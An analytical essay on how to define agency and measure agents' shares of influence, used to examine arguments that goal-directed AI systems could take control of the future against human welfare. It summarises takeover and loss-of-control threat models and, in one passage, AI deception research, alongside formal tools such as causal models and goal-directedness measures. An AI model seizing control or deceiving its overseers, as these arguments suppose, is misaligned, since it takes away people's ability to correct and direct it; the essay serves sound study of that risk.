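# Defining agency and measuring agents' relative influence over the future

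## The question and the concepts it needs

An agent is a system that acts toward goals, or that observers describe as doing so. People are the standard case, and animals, firms, governments and some computer programs are candidates. Agents differ in how much of the future depends on them, and philosophers, political scientists and computer scientists have all tried to describe or measure that difference. Defining an agent and comparing agents' influence are separate problems, but assessing the well-known claim that AI agents may come to control the future requires doing both.

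AI Impacts, a research project on the long-run effects of AI, gives a short version of the argument in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People will build AI systems that are agents, in the sense that they pursue goals autonomously.
2. People won't work out how to give such systems goals compatible with human welfare.
3. Developers will build, or competition will select, highly competent systems, and these will gain the power to achieve their goals.
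4. So AI systems will be the main controllers of the future, and they will direct it against long-run human welfare.

The argument depends on the words "agents" and "controlled", and neither has a settled meaning. A longer version, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), explains agency as goal-directedness. A goal-directed system, in this sense, systematically chooses actions that raise the probability of some states of the world over others. This definition is deliberately weak so that it covers human beings, whose preferences are often inconsistent but who still bring about certain outcomes on the whole. But it also covers horses, which AI Impacts grants are weakly agentic without being zealous about anything, and plausibly worth more to their owners that way. So step 1 could be true of horse-like systems, while step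 4 needs something far more single-minded. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* raises the same worry that the goal-directedness customers pay for may not be the kind that implies a drive to control everything. There is also no standard definition of "agent". Chai and Railton (2026) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* that definitions vary with the purposes behind them.

AI Impacts doesn't define "control". In the longer version, superhuman AI systems control the future well enough either to satisfy their own goals or to take it from humans and bring about a future that nobody wants. The second case is quite different from the first, because events then follow no one's goals, and it is odd to call that control by anybody. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on losing control to AI and finds that other extensive discussions,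 too, often leave unclear what control is or exactly what humans would lose.

None of this refutes the argument, which AI Impacts itself calls suggestive but not watertight. AI Impacts' *Scenario*, a page on malign AI agents controlling the future, concludes that the risk is substantial although no known argument for it is strongly compelling. But the argument's strength is hard to judge until its terms are defined.

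### Influence, power and control

In their work on causal models of agency, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use the example of a Mr Jones, who can turn his garden sprinkler on or leave it off. His *influence* is the difference his choice makes to the probabilities of later events, such as his grass turning green. His influence on the lawn can be large in a drought and close to zero in a wet week.

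*Power* is the capacity to have influence, whether or not it is used. Suppose a timer runs the sprinkler, and Mr Jones could override it at any time but doesn't think about the garden all July. He has power over the lawn all month but never exercises it. Philosophers often want a notion of this kind. For example, Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, defines one agent's power over another as an ability to direct what the other does, which an agent can have without ever using it. The distinction matters for the AI argument because a survey of what AI systems have brought about so far would miss a system that could decide a great deal but hasn't yet done so.

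*Control* is influence directed so that outcomes follow the agent's goals. If a neighbour's toddler turns the tap, she influences the lawn as much as Mr Jones would by turning it, but she doesn't control the lawn because she has no goal for it. Mr Jones can also get the lawn he wants without controlling it, if it rains all summer.

Chin and colleagues build that last point into their definition. An entity is in control if it can choose goals that it has a realistic chance of reaching and that wouldn't come about anyway, and can then reach them reliably. Humanity doesn't control the sunrise, which will happen whatever anyone does. A person who hopes to win the lottery without cheating isn't in control of the result, even if the ticket wins, because nobody can do that reliably. Chin and colleagues let the context determine how much reliability is enough. Unlike the usage above, theirs counts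 the ability itself as control, so an idle Mr Jones in July might already be in control of his grass. On the narrower usage, he has power over the grass, and control begins when he uses the sprinkler to get the lawn he wants.

### Why the question is comparative

The claim that "the machines will control the future" is incomplete unless it specifies which events, over what period, and compared with whom. A driverless taxi shows how much depends on these. As Chai and Railton describe it, the passenger names a destination and the vehicle works out the rest, including split-second decisions that leave no time to consult a human. Over the next ten seconds, the car has nearly all the influence over events such as braking and changing lanes, and the passenger has almost none. Over the next hour, the passenger has most of the influence over which part of town they end up in. If the comparison includes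 the company that owns the fleet, the ranking changes again even though the car is the same, because the company could withdraw every car tonight.

The taxi example also raises a problem for one argument that humans will lose out. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, AI systems become better than people at making decisions, so people hand most decisions to them and lose control of the future. But if control is measured by who makes most of the decisions, the taxi passenger has lost control of the journey. AI Impacts notes that having far superior software doesn't generally seem to disempower people, even when the software makes many "decisions" in carrying out their wishes. It contrasts this with a child monarch, who holds office but is so much less competent than his advisers that he struggles to act in his own interests. The important difference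 is plausibly whether the person who delegates can check the result and redirect the work. A passenger can see whether the taxi has reached the station, while a child monarch may have no idea whether a treaty served him.

Who the rivals are matters just as much. AI Impacts points out that an advanced AI system should be compared with people using the best available technology, including other AI systems, rather than with an unaided person, and that it is unclear how large the AI advantage would then be. It also concedes that the argument seems to apply to corporations, so its defenders must explain why corporations haven't already taken control of the future. AI Impacts considers the argument's success a quantitative question that depends on factors such as how many badly motivated systems there are and how much smarter they are than everyone else.

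Measures of influence also depend on whether humanity is counted as one agent or as many. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" for the case in which humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation, and he treats it as a matter of degree. A world under one human dictator is not disenfranchised in this sense, because a human still decides. Humanity as a single agent has lost no influence to machines in that world, even though nearly every person, counted individually, has lost nearly all of theirs.

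The total amount of control can also change, so humans can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. The courts get worse at reaching their goals, even if no AI system gets better at reaching any. An agent's *share of influence* is its influence over a stated set of events as a fraction of the total for a stated set of agents. This share can therefore hold steady while everyone's control declines.

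### The formal tools

A *causal model* is a set of variables, with arrows from each variable to the ones it directly affects and a rule for how each responds. For Mr Jones's garden three variables will do: the weather, the sprinkler and the grass. The weather affects the grass. It also affects the sprinkler, because Mr Jones looks at the sky before deciding. Suppose half of all weeks are dry and half wet, with these made-up figures:

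| Week | Chance that Mr Jones waters | Chance of green grass, sprinkler off | Chance of green grass, sprinkler on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 80% | 10% | 60% |
| Wet | 20% | 90% | 90% |

A neighbour who kept a diary would find green grass in 66% of the weeks when the sprinkler ran and in 74% of the weeks when it didn't. Watering helps the lawn, but these figures make it look harmful because Mr Jones mostly waters in dry weeks, when the grass is less likely to be green. To find the sprinkler's own effect, the neighbour needs an *intervention*, which means setting the sprinkler from outside, whatever the weather, and seeing what changes as a result. The grass is green in 75% of weeks (the average of 60 and 90) with the sprinkler forced on every week, and in 50% with it forced off. Measured this way, Mr Jones's influence over the lawn is 25 percentage points.

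An intervention concerns what would happen in general, while a *counterfactual* concerns what would have happened in one particular case. Suppose last week was dry, the sprinkler was off and the grass went brown. Would it have been green if Mr Jones had watered? To answer, we hold fixed whatever else was true of that week and change only the sprinkler. If we assume that watering never turns green grass brown, dry weeks come in three kinds: in 10% the grass is green regardless, in 50% it is green only with water, and in 40% it is brown regardless. Last week's brown grass rules out the first kind, which leaves 50 chances in 90, or about 56%, that watering would have kept it green. This is slightly below the 60% for dry weeks in general, because the brown grass is some evidence that it would have been brown even with water.

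The column of the table that describes Mr Jones's habits is a *policy*, a rule that gives an agent's action, or its probabilities of acting, for each situation the agent can observe. The usual way to score how well a policy serves a goal is *expected utility*. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the agent, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. Say Mr Jones gets a utility of 10 from a green lawn and 0 from a brown one, and loses 2 for the bother of watering. In a dry week, the expected utility is 4 if he waters (60% of 10, minus 2) and 1 if he doesn't. In a wet week, it is 7 if he waters and 9 if he doesn't. His actual habits average 6.0 a week. The best policy, watering in every dry week and no wet one, would average 6.5. An agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility is a utility maximiser, which AI Impacts cites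 as one well-defined version of goal-directedness. Mr Jones isn't one, because he waters in only 80% of dry weeks and still waters in 20% of wet ones, but he is clearly trying to keep his grass green.

A *Markov decision process* extends the single-week model to a sequence of steps. At each step the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the state and action together fix the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Given the present state, earlier history doesn't affect these probabilities, which is what "Markov" means. Suppose Mr Jones's tank holds enough for one watering and refills only in a wet week. This week is dry, the tank is full and he cares about two weeks. If he waters now, he gets 4 this week and then, with an empty tank, 1 if next week is dry or 9 if it is wet, for an expected total of 9. If he saves the water, he gets 1 this week and then 4 if next week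 is dry or 9 if it is wet, for an expected total of 7.5, so he should water now. A single-week model can't represent how his choice this week affects what he can do next week.

The remaining tools measure information. *Entropy* is the amount of uncertainty about a variable, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out which one occurred. In general, entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign changed. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict. *Mutual information* is the average drop in uncertainty about one variable from learning the value of another. If a switch fully controls a lamp, and someone sets the switch by tossing a fair coin, the mutual information between switch and lamp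 is 1 bit. It is zero if the switch has no effect on the lamp.

Mutual information doesn't by itself distinguish cause from correlation, so it needs the same care as the diary. If Mr Jones lets a fair coin decide whether to water, so that the weather no longer affects the sprinkler, the sprinkler carries about 0.05 bits about the grass. In his ordinary weeks it carries less than 0.01. An influence of 25 percentage points comes to so few bits because bits measure the reduction in uncertainty, and the colour of the grass remains very uncertain even when the sprinkler's setting is known. MacDermott and colleagues list measures of influence based on information and on Markov decision processes among the existing proposals, and there is no reason to expect such different quantities always to rank agents in the same order.

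### A committee of three

Comparing agents requires at least two, so consider a committee whose members, A, B and C, hold 50, 49 and 1 votes. Each member casts all of their votes either for or against a project, which passes if it gets at least 51 of the 100. The causal model has three choices, each with an arrow to the same outcome. An intervention sets one member's choice and leaves the other two unchanged.

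The outcome of a committee decision depends only on whether the total reaches 51 votes, so the members' shares of the votes (50%, 49% and 1%) may not be their shares of influence over the committee's decisions. For example, B may not have forty-nine times as much influence as C, even though it has forty-nine times as many votes.

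## Philosophical accounts of what an agent is

The arithmetic for the committee of three is the same whoever holds the votes. But if A is a person, B a company and C a computer program, it isn't obvious that all three are agents, and anyone comparing agents' influence has to decide which things to include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry observes that, in a broad sense, anything with effects acts on other things, as acid acts on metal, so agents are nearly everywhere. This is the loosest definition, and it doesn't help because "agent" would then mean no more than "thing with influence". Most philosophers have a narrower definition in mind, but they disagree a great deal about how narrow it should be.

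### Acting for reasons

A woman comes home, flicks a switch to light the hall, and so alerts a burglar she didn't know was there. Alerting the burglar is something she did, even though she didn't mean to. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who set the terms of the modern debate, held that an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. Turning on the light and alerting the burglar are the same event, which is intentional under the first description but not the second. Tripping on the doormat would not be intentional under any description, so it would merely happen to her. Anscombe and Davidson also held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason, which combines a goal with an idea of how to reach it. The woman wants to see the hall, and she thinks the switch will let her.

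Davidson added that the reason someone acts on is the one that causes them to act. A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. The woman might also want to annoy a neighbour who hates lit windows, but that may not be why she flicked the switch. In the resulting theory, known as the standard theory of agency, an agent is a being whose beliefs, desires and intentions cause suitable movements in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes causal theories of this kind as possibly the most widely accepted view of intentional action. Anscombe didn't share the causal part, and the encyclopedia lists her among the critics who think that any attempt to build action out of simpler components will fail.

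How many creatures qualify as agents depends on what it takes to have a belief. Tomczyk (2024) explains in *I Act Therefore I Live* that, for Davidson, a believer must have the concepts of truth and falsity, which require language, so only human beings are agents. Other philosophers credit an animal with beliefs and desires whenever that best explains its behaviour. This test is sometimes inconclusive, because a simple drive, with no mental picture of a goal, can explain what an animal does just as well as a desire would.

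### Deviant causal chains

The weak point of the standard theory is the phrase "in the right way". Suppose a man sets out by car to kill his uncle for the inheritance, and on the way accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. His intention caused the death he intended, yet he didn't kill his uncle intentionally. In Davidson's example, a climber intends to loosen his hold on a rope to rid himself of the weight and danger of the man hanging from it. The intention unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire, intention and movement occur in the right causal order, but losing his grip is not an action of his.

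Philosophers usually deal with the nephew's case by pointing out that people intend a route as well as an end, and the uncle died by a route that wasn't part of the plan. The climber's case is harder, because he could simply loosen his grip, with no intermediate steps for a plan to specify. Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop proposed that deviant chains lack sensitivity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, different mental causes in a deviant chain wouldn't have produced correspondingly different results. If the climber had intended to let go with only his left hand, his nerves would still have loosened both hands, whereas in ordinary action the movement would have changed with the intention. This counterfactual test doesn't seem to be enough, though. If a surgeon read the climber's intentions off a scanner and worked his hands to match, the movements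 would be perfectly sensitive to what he intended, but many people would still hesitate to call them his actions.

There is no agreed solution. Davidson was pessimistic about finding one and suggested that the standard theory gives only necessary conditions for agency. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) recommends giving up causal theories and treating control as the mark of agency, following Harry Frankfurt's idea that an agent guides a movement while it is happening. This fits the climber, who has lost control of his hands. But if a theory doesn't explain this kind of bodily control, it improves little on saying that the movement must be caused "in the right way".

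The nephew lacked a different kind of control. His uncle's death depended on his choice to drive and served his goal, but he got what he wanted by luck, like the honest lottery winner.

### Endorsement and plans

Frankfurt thought that persons differ from other agents because they form *second-order desires*, which are desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want one. By forming such desires, persons identify with some of their motives and not others. A dog wants its dinner, but presumably has no view on whether hunger ought to move it. Gary Watson made the well-known objection that a second-order desire is just one more desire, and it isn't clear why it should represent what the smoker really wants any more than the craving does. Adding a third-order desire would raise the same question.

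Michael Bratman's account of agency adds plans to beliefs and desires. He argued that an intention is more than a belief combined with a desire because it settles what to do. Someone who decides in January to run a marathon in October stops debating whether to run and starts working out how to train. She may also adopt a standing commitment to ignore the wish to stay in bed. Such commitments, which Bratman calls self-governing policies, determine in advance which desires count as reasons. He thinks they can represent the agent's own standpoint because they help maintain her identity over time.

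These requirements don't have to replace the standard theory. Alfred Mele, who defended it against a related complaint, pointed out that someone who takes part in her own action half-heartedly still takes part. A smoker who lights a cigarette against her own wishes has still lit it. So it seems better to treat endorsement and planning as features that some agents have and others lack. Planning matters more for control of the future. A system could keep to a plan for ten years without any opinion about its own desires, but one that wholeheartedly endorsed its motives and forgot its plans every night would struggle to steer events over a decade.

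### Agents without minds

Another approach starts with the simplest living things and works upwards. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) object that most definitions in AI and cognitive science rest on terms that themselves need explaining. For example, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. But perceiving and acting are hardly clearer concepts than agency.

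Barandiaran and colleagues propose that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings (individuality), be an active source of its exchanges with them (interactional asymmetry), and regulate those exchanges by norms that come from its own organisation (normativity). Gas in a container lacks individuality because only the container sets its boundary, whereas a cell builds and repairs its own membrane. When a mother cat pulls her kitten close, the kitten gets the warmth it needs but doesn't meet the asymmetry condition, because the mother is the one acting. The tremors of Parkinson's disease start in the patient's own body, but they aren't her actions because they serve no norm of hers. A system with norms of this kind can fail to meet them, as a bacterium does when it finds no food, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity.

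Asymmetry turned out to be the hardest condition to pin down. One might say that the agent is whichever side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistical measures of influence, such as mutual information, also fall short. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it look much the same on the way down, because gravity dominates both descents. The difference is that the diver jumped, and so changed the terms of her interaction with the world. Barandiaran and colleagues call this modulation and express it in three equations, here in slightly simplified notation:

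- dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)
- dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)
- Δp = H(S), over some interval T

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The equations for S and E are symmetrical because the change in each state depends on both states. The equation for Δp breaks this symmetry. Here p is some part of the conditions in Q, and for a limited time the agent's state changes it, while the environment typically does nothing comparable. For example, a diver who jumps changes her conditions from solid ground to free fall.

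The full definition describes an agent as a network of processes that keep one another going and would run down if separated. The network also adjusts its exchanges with its environment in ways that help sustain it. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets this definition. Life is sufficient for agency on this account but not necessary, because the processes could in principle be social habits or patterns of brain activity instead of chemical reactions. The definition applies to one kind of interaction at a time, so a patient with Parkinson's disease is an agent when she crosses the room but not when she trembles. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) extends the approach from protocells, the simplest cell-like systems, to human autonomy.

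The requirement of self-maintenance seems hardest to apply to humans. Tomczyk points out that writing a book or voting in an election doesn't directly serve the body's survival. Defenders can reply that a person's identity consists of habits and relationships as well as cells, and that these need maintaining too. But the requirement excludes less as more kinds of self are counted. It also draws the line in an odd place for anyone interested in control. A chess program that beats every opponent isn't an agent under this requirement, because it has no stake in winning. A program that paid for its own servers and repaired its own code would come closer to being one, even if it played worse chess.

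### The intentional stance

The easiest way to predict a strong chess program's next move is to suppose that it wants to win and knows the rules. Daniel Dennett called this approach the *intentional stance*. In his view, it is appropriate to credit a system with beliefs, desires and agency when doing so lets us predict its behaviour successfully. Tomczyk reports that Dennett considered it pointless, if not meaningless, to ask whether the system is *really* autonomous. This view allows for machine agents, and computer scientists have since built formal tests along similar lines.

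Realists reply that a system isn't an agent just because it is useful to treat it as one. They think an agent must have internal states that really represent the world and its own aims. They can point out that people see minds far too readily. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers described simple shapes moving around a screen in terms of wants and intentions. Dennett's test is stricter, since it requires successful prediction. But suppose a chess program only looked up each move in an enormous prepared table. An opponent could predict its moves by treating it as a player who wants to win, even though it seems to want nothing.

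Barandiaran and colleagues have a different objection to relying on observers. If a system counts as an individual only because an observer picks it out, then the observer, who is also an agent, needs another observer, and so on without end. This is a good argument against the idea that observers create agents, but Dennett can probably escape it, because a pattern in a system's behaviour can exist whether or not anyone exploits it. The lookup table also helps the realist less than it first appears. While the game stays within the table, the opponent loses whether the moves are looked up or worked out. In a position that the table leaves out, a program that could work out good moves would still play well, but the table would contain no move, so the intentional stance would stop predicting its behaviour too. Realists are right that internal structure matters, but for forecasting a system's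 influence it matters mainly because it affects what the system will do in new circumstances.

### Agency as something people grant

Some social scientists think agency is a social status, much like rank or marriage. Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* (2025) that agency arises when people treat something as an agent and hold it to account. They consider it incoherent to treat agency as an individual property of an AI model, and nonsensical to say that this property is increasing.

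Timaite and Castelle draw their evidence from sociology and linguistic anthropology. Samoan grammar, for example, can give clues to whom a speaker regards as an agent. In an experiment with ChatGPT, some participants regarded the chatbot as an agent and others didn't. Timaite and Castelle take their working definition, which combines flexibility with accountability, from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Flexibility is the capacity to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. Accountability concerns how others respond, by praising or blaming and by recognising rights and duties. When Timaite and Castelle graded six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research, they found control and purposeful design in all six, but any element of accountability in only one. They add that calling models "agentic" is convenient for companies because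 it can shift blame from the developer to the model.

The worry about blame is reasonable whatever agency turns out to be, but the charge of incoherence is much weaker. Timaite and Castelle define flexibility as a capacity, and a model, or a person and a model working together, can have more or less of it. Their definition therefore makes agency only partly social. People can also disagree about who is an agent even if there is an underlying property, just as they disagree about who is drunk although drunkenness is a condition of the drinker.

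Timaite and Castelle conclude that language models are agents, but only for the researchers who ascribe agency to them. This makes it hard to say what those researchers have got wrong. Yet Timaite and Castelle clearly think the researchers are mistaken, because they endorse the complaint that people who run experiments on AI deception assume the qualities they claim to discover. That complaint may be fair, but it is about whether the model itself has those qualities.

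Timaite and Castelle could reply that scattered opinions aren't enough, since they expect AI agency to become coherent only when people ascribe accountability consistently or the law enforces it. They mention that California has both granted and revoked permission for driverless cars to operate. A car that loses its permit loses influence over traffic, even if its software stays the same. This shows that social recognition can give or remove power, but not that agency consists of social recognition.

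Chai and Railton suggest how agency could "increase" without being measured on a single scale. They describe each agent by a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees: representing the world, pursuing goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. We could then meaningfully call one system more of an agent than another if it scored higher on some capacities and lower on none. If it planned better but needed more supervision, there might be no answer to which system was more of an agent.

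### Five cases

The table applies each account to a thermostat, a bacterium, an ordinary adult, a firm, and a language model that software has connected to tools and given a task. Some verdicts concern cases the account's author didn't discuss. The columns for Frankfurt and Bratman show whether the system has the fuller kind of agency each philosopher describes.

| Case | Standard theory | Frankfurt | Bratman | Barandiaran and colleagues | Dennett | Relational view |
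|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | Barely | No |
| Bacterium | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Firm | Disputed | Disputed | Arguably | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Language model with tools | Disputed | Doubtful | Partly | No | Yes | Only where people hold it to account |

Saying that a thermostat "wants the room at 20 degrees" predicts its behaviour well, but so does describing it as a sensor and a switch, so the intentional stance adds almost nothing. Chai and Railton similarly hold that motion-sensitive light switches have only the most minimal form of agency. The thermostat also has no stake in the temperature, because the norm of 20 degrees belongs to its owner. A bacterium does have a stake in finding sugar, but it has no beliefs by Davidson's standard, and people don't hold it responsible for the infections it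 causes.

On the standard theory, the firm is an agent only if groups can have beliefs and desires of their own. Firms adopt plans and commitments that last for years, so they may meet Bratman's requirement more easily than Frankfurt's. Tomczyk argues that some groups also satisfy Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, because members' dealings with one another generate the norms that hold the group together. She reports John Mingers's objection that a group doesn't produce its own members, who can leave or belong to several groups at once. Niklas Luhmann's theory avoids this objection by treating communications, not people, as the parts of a social system, but Mingers replies that Luhmann doesn't explain how communications arise from people's interactions. On the relational view, the firm easily counts as an agent because courts hold firms liable.

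The accounts differ most over language models. Davidson held that thought requires language, which these models use fluently, but realists can still doubt that anything inside them amounts to a belief. Timaite and Castelle cite Kockelman's argument that such models have only a tenuous relation to anything outside text. But he was discussing models without outside software, and a model that runs a program and reads the error message has at least some contact with the world. Chai and Railton note that current AI agents form and evaluate plans and sub-goals, although people still set most of their final goals. Such planning partly satisfies Bratman's account. A model can also write that it endorses its motives, but this is poor evidence that any endorsement governs what it does. Ordinarily, finishing a task does nothing to sustain the model, so it isn't an agent on Barandiaran and colleagues'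 account.

### Who goes on the list

A definition of agency matters for questions about control, which requires goals, and about shares of influence, which require a list of agents. It isn't needed to measure the influence of a storm or a thermostat. Suppose that, on some measure, a supermarket's managers have 30 units of influence over next month's prices and its pricing program has 70. If only beings that endorse their desires count as agents, the program is excluded and the managers hold 100% of the influence. They still hold 100% if the program improves and the split becomes 5 to 95. On such a demanding account, the prediction that humans won't lose their share to software is true by definition, however much influence the software gains. Crediting the program's influence to the managers who installed it would be plausible only if they could check and redirect its work, as a taxi passenger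 can with a driver.

A permissive account has the opposite problem, because it counts the thermostat as an agent. Measuring influence by counting decisions would then imply that the thermostat controls the heating, just as it would imply that the taxi controls the journey, even though the thermostat only switches according to the temperature the householder chose. It is probably still better to err on the permissive side, because a good measure of influence could show that the thermostat contributes little to the outcome, but no measure can account for a powerful system that the definition excludes. The permissive approach still needs a way to tell whether a system's behaviour is directed at an outcome or merely produces it.

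## Formal tests for whether a system is an agent

One way to tell whether a system is aiming at an outcome or merely producing it is to compare how well a goal-based description and a mechanical one predict its behaviour. A falling stone always reaches the ground, but supposing that it wants to doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. The goal-based description works better for a strong Go program, as it does for a chess program, because a mechanical description of the Go program's network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) takes examples of this kind from Dennett and turns the comparison into a calculation.

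### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues use "device" for a system that an observer describes by a rule from inputs to outputs, and "agent" for one that the observer describes by the goal it pursues. The observer starts with even odds between the two, works out how probable each hypothesis makes the observed behaviour, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the system's actions, given its inputs, if it is an agent, and D is their probability if it is a device. The observer doesn't know what goal the agent would have or what rule the device would follow, so A is an average over many possible goals and D is an average over many possible rules.

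In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent heads for one balloon and makes mistakes at some rate. Each possible device chooses its next move based only on its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, also with some errors. The table gives the surprise of each path under each hypothesis, defined as the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability under that hypothesis. A lower number means a better prediction.

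| Path of the triangle | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

On the straight path, the gap of about 6.85 makes the agent hypothesis about 940 times as probable as the device hypothesis. On the roundabout route, the triangle took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the test still classified it as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule would probably never have got there. For the triangle that turns at walls, the rule "turn right at a wall" predicts its path far better than a desire to avoid walls does.

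These verdicts depend heavily on which hypotheses the observer considers. The triangle that changed balloons was classified as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals. With fixed goals, the surprise under the agent hypothesis rises to 92.1 and the triangle is classified as a device. The random walker has a 92% probability of being a device, although neither description fits it well, because the calculation considers only agents and devices. The test can also fail to separate the two if the list of devices is too broad. A list of every computer program includes programs that plan a route to a goal, so any agent can be described as a device in little more than the fixed length of such a planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run. They present their definition as relative to the observer. For a thermostat,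 which is about as easy to describe one way as the other, a slight change in the observer's assumptions could change the verdict.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

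Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which before it moves. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose it moves toward the cheese 80% of the time.

The hypothesis that the mouse is after the cheese doesn't yet predict anything definite, because a mouse can pursue cheese well or badly. For each level of average utility the mouse could attain, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the highest-entropy policy that reaches it, meaning the one that is otherwise as random as possible. Choosing a less random policy would mean assuming more about the mouse than how well it does.

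Finding this policy is a standard exercise in calculus. Write p(d) for the probability of choosing option d and U(d) for its expected utility. We want the largest entropy, −Σ p(d) ln p(d), for a fixed average utility Σ p(d)U(d), with probabilities that add up to 1. Introducing a multiplier for each constraint (β for the average utility and λ for the total probability) and setting the derivative to zero gives

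−ln p(d) − 1 + βU(d) + λ = 0

and therefore

p(d) = exp(βU(d)) / Σ exp(βU(d′))

where the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the choice is completely random, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain. A negative β describes a system that tends to choose the worse option.

For the mouse, the probability of moving toward the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β). This equals 0.8 when β = ln 2, and the average utility is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The prediction's score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever the mouse did, which is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess scores ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best model predicts every move with certainty and scores 0, so its MEG is 0.69 nats, or exactly one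 bit.

With several decisions in a row, as in a Markov decision process, the general formula is

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln p_β(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here s is what the agent observes at each decision, n is the number of options it has, the sum runs over the decisions, and the average E is taken over the system's actual behavior. The value of an option must include what it makes possible later, so the calculation works backwards from the last step. At the best-fitting β, the model's average utility equals the real system's, and a computer can find this β by adjusting it gradually.

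MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is never negative and that its maximum is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision. It therefore measures how much evidence there is for a goal, and longer tasks offer more evidence. Our 80% mouse would score 0.77 over four separate trials, more than a perfect mouse scores in one. They also prove that rescaling the utility function makes no difference, because doubling every utility halves β. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would improve the prediction score for a perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, even though its preferences were the same. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its moves are just as predictable from the utility function as a perfect mouse's. One could attach a minus sign to the score of any policy that does worse than chance.

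Another theorem shows that MEG is zero for a system that can't affect the outcome. Every policy then earns the same utility, so the most random policy is the only model left. By this measure, a system can't count as pursuing an outcome it has no influence over.

The theorem most relevant to long-run control is about intermediate steps. Suppose Mr Jones waters his lawn to win a competition in August, and what he does now can affect the result only through the state of the grass tomorrow. Then his MEG for some goal about tomorrow's grass is at least as high as his MEG for the competition. An observer can therefore find evidence before August that he is aiming at something, but can't tell from tomorrow's grass whether he is aiming at a prize or just at a nice lawn.

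### CliffWorld and the choice of variables

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top row. On 30% of moves, wind carries it an extra square upward. The goal is worth +10, the cliff −10 and every other square −1. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the optimal policy for each version. They used both the real reward and the utility function that best predicted the policy, which they searched for with a small neural network.

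| Squares in the goal | MEG for the real reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues explain the falling scores by saying that more policies do well when the goal is larger, so doing well is weaker evidence of trying. That doesn't explain the small rise between three squares and four. The scores in the last column stay high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest part of the goal, so a narrower goal predicts its behaviour better than the one the designers gave it. With one goal square, the search scored lower than the real reward, so it presumably missed the best answer. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search gives only a lower bound.

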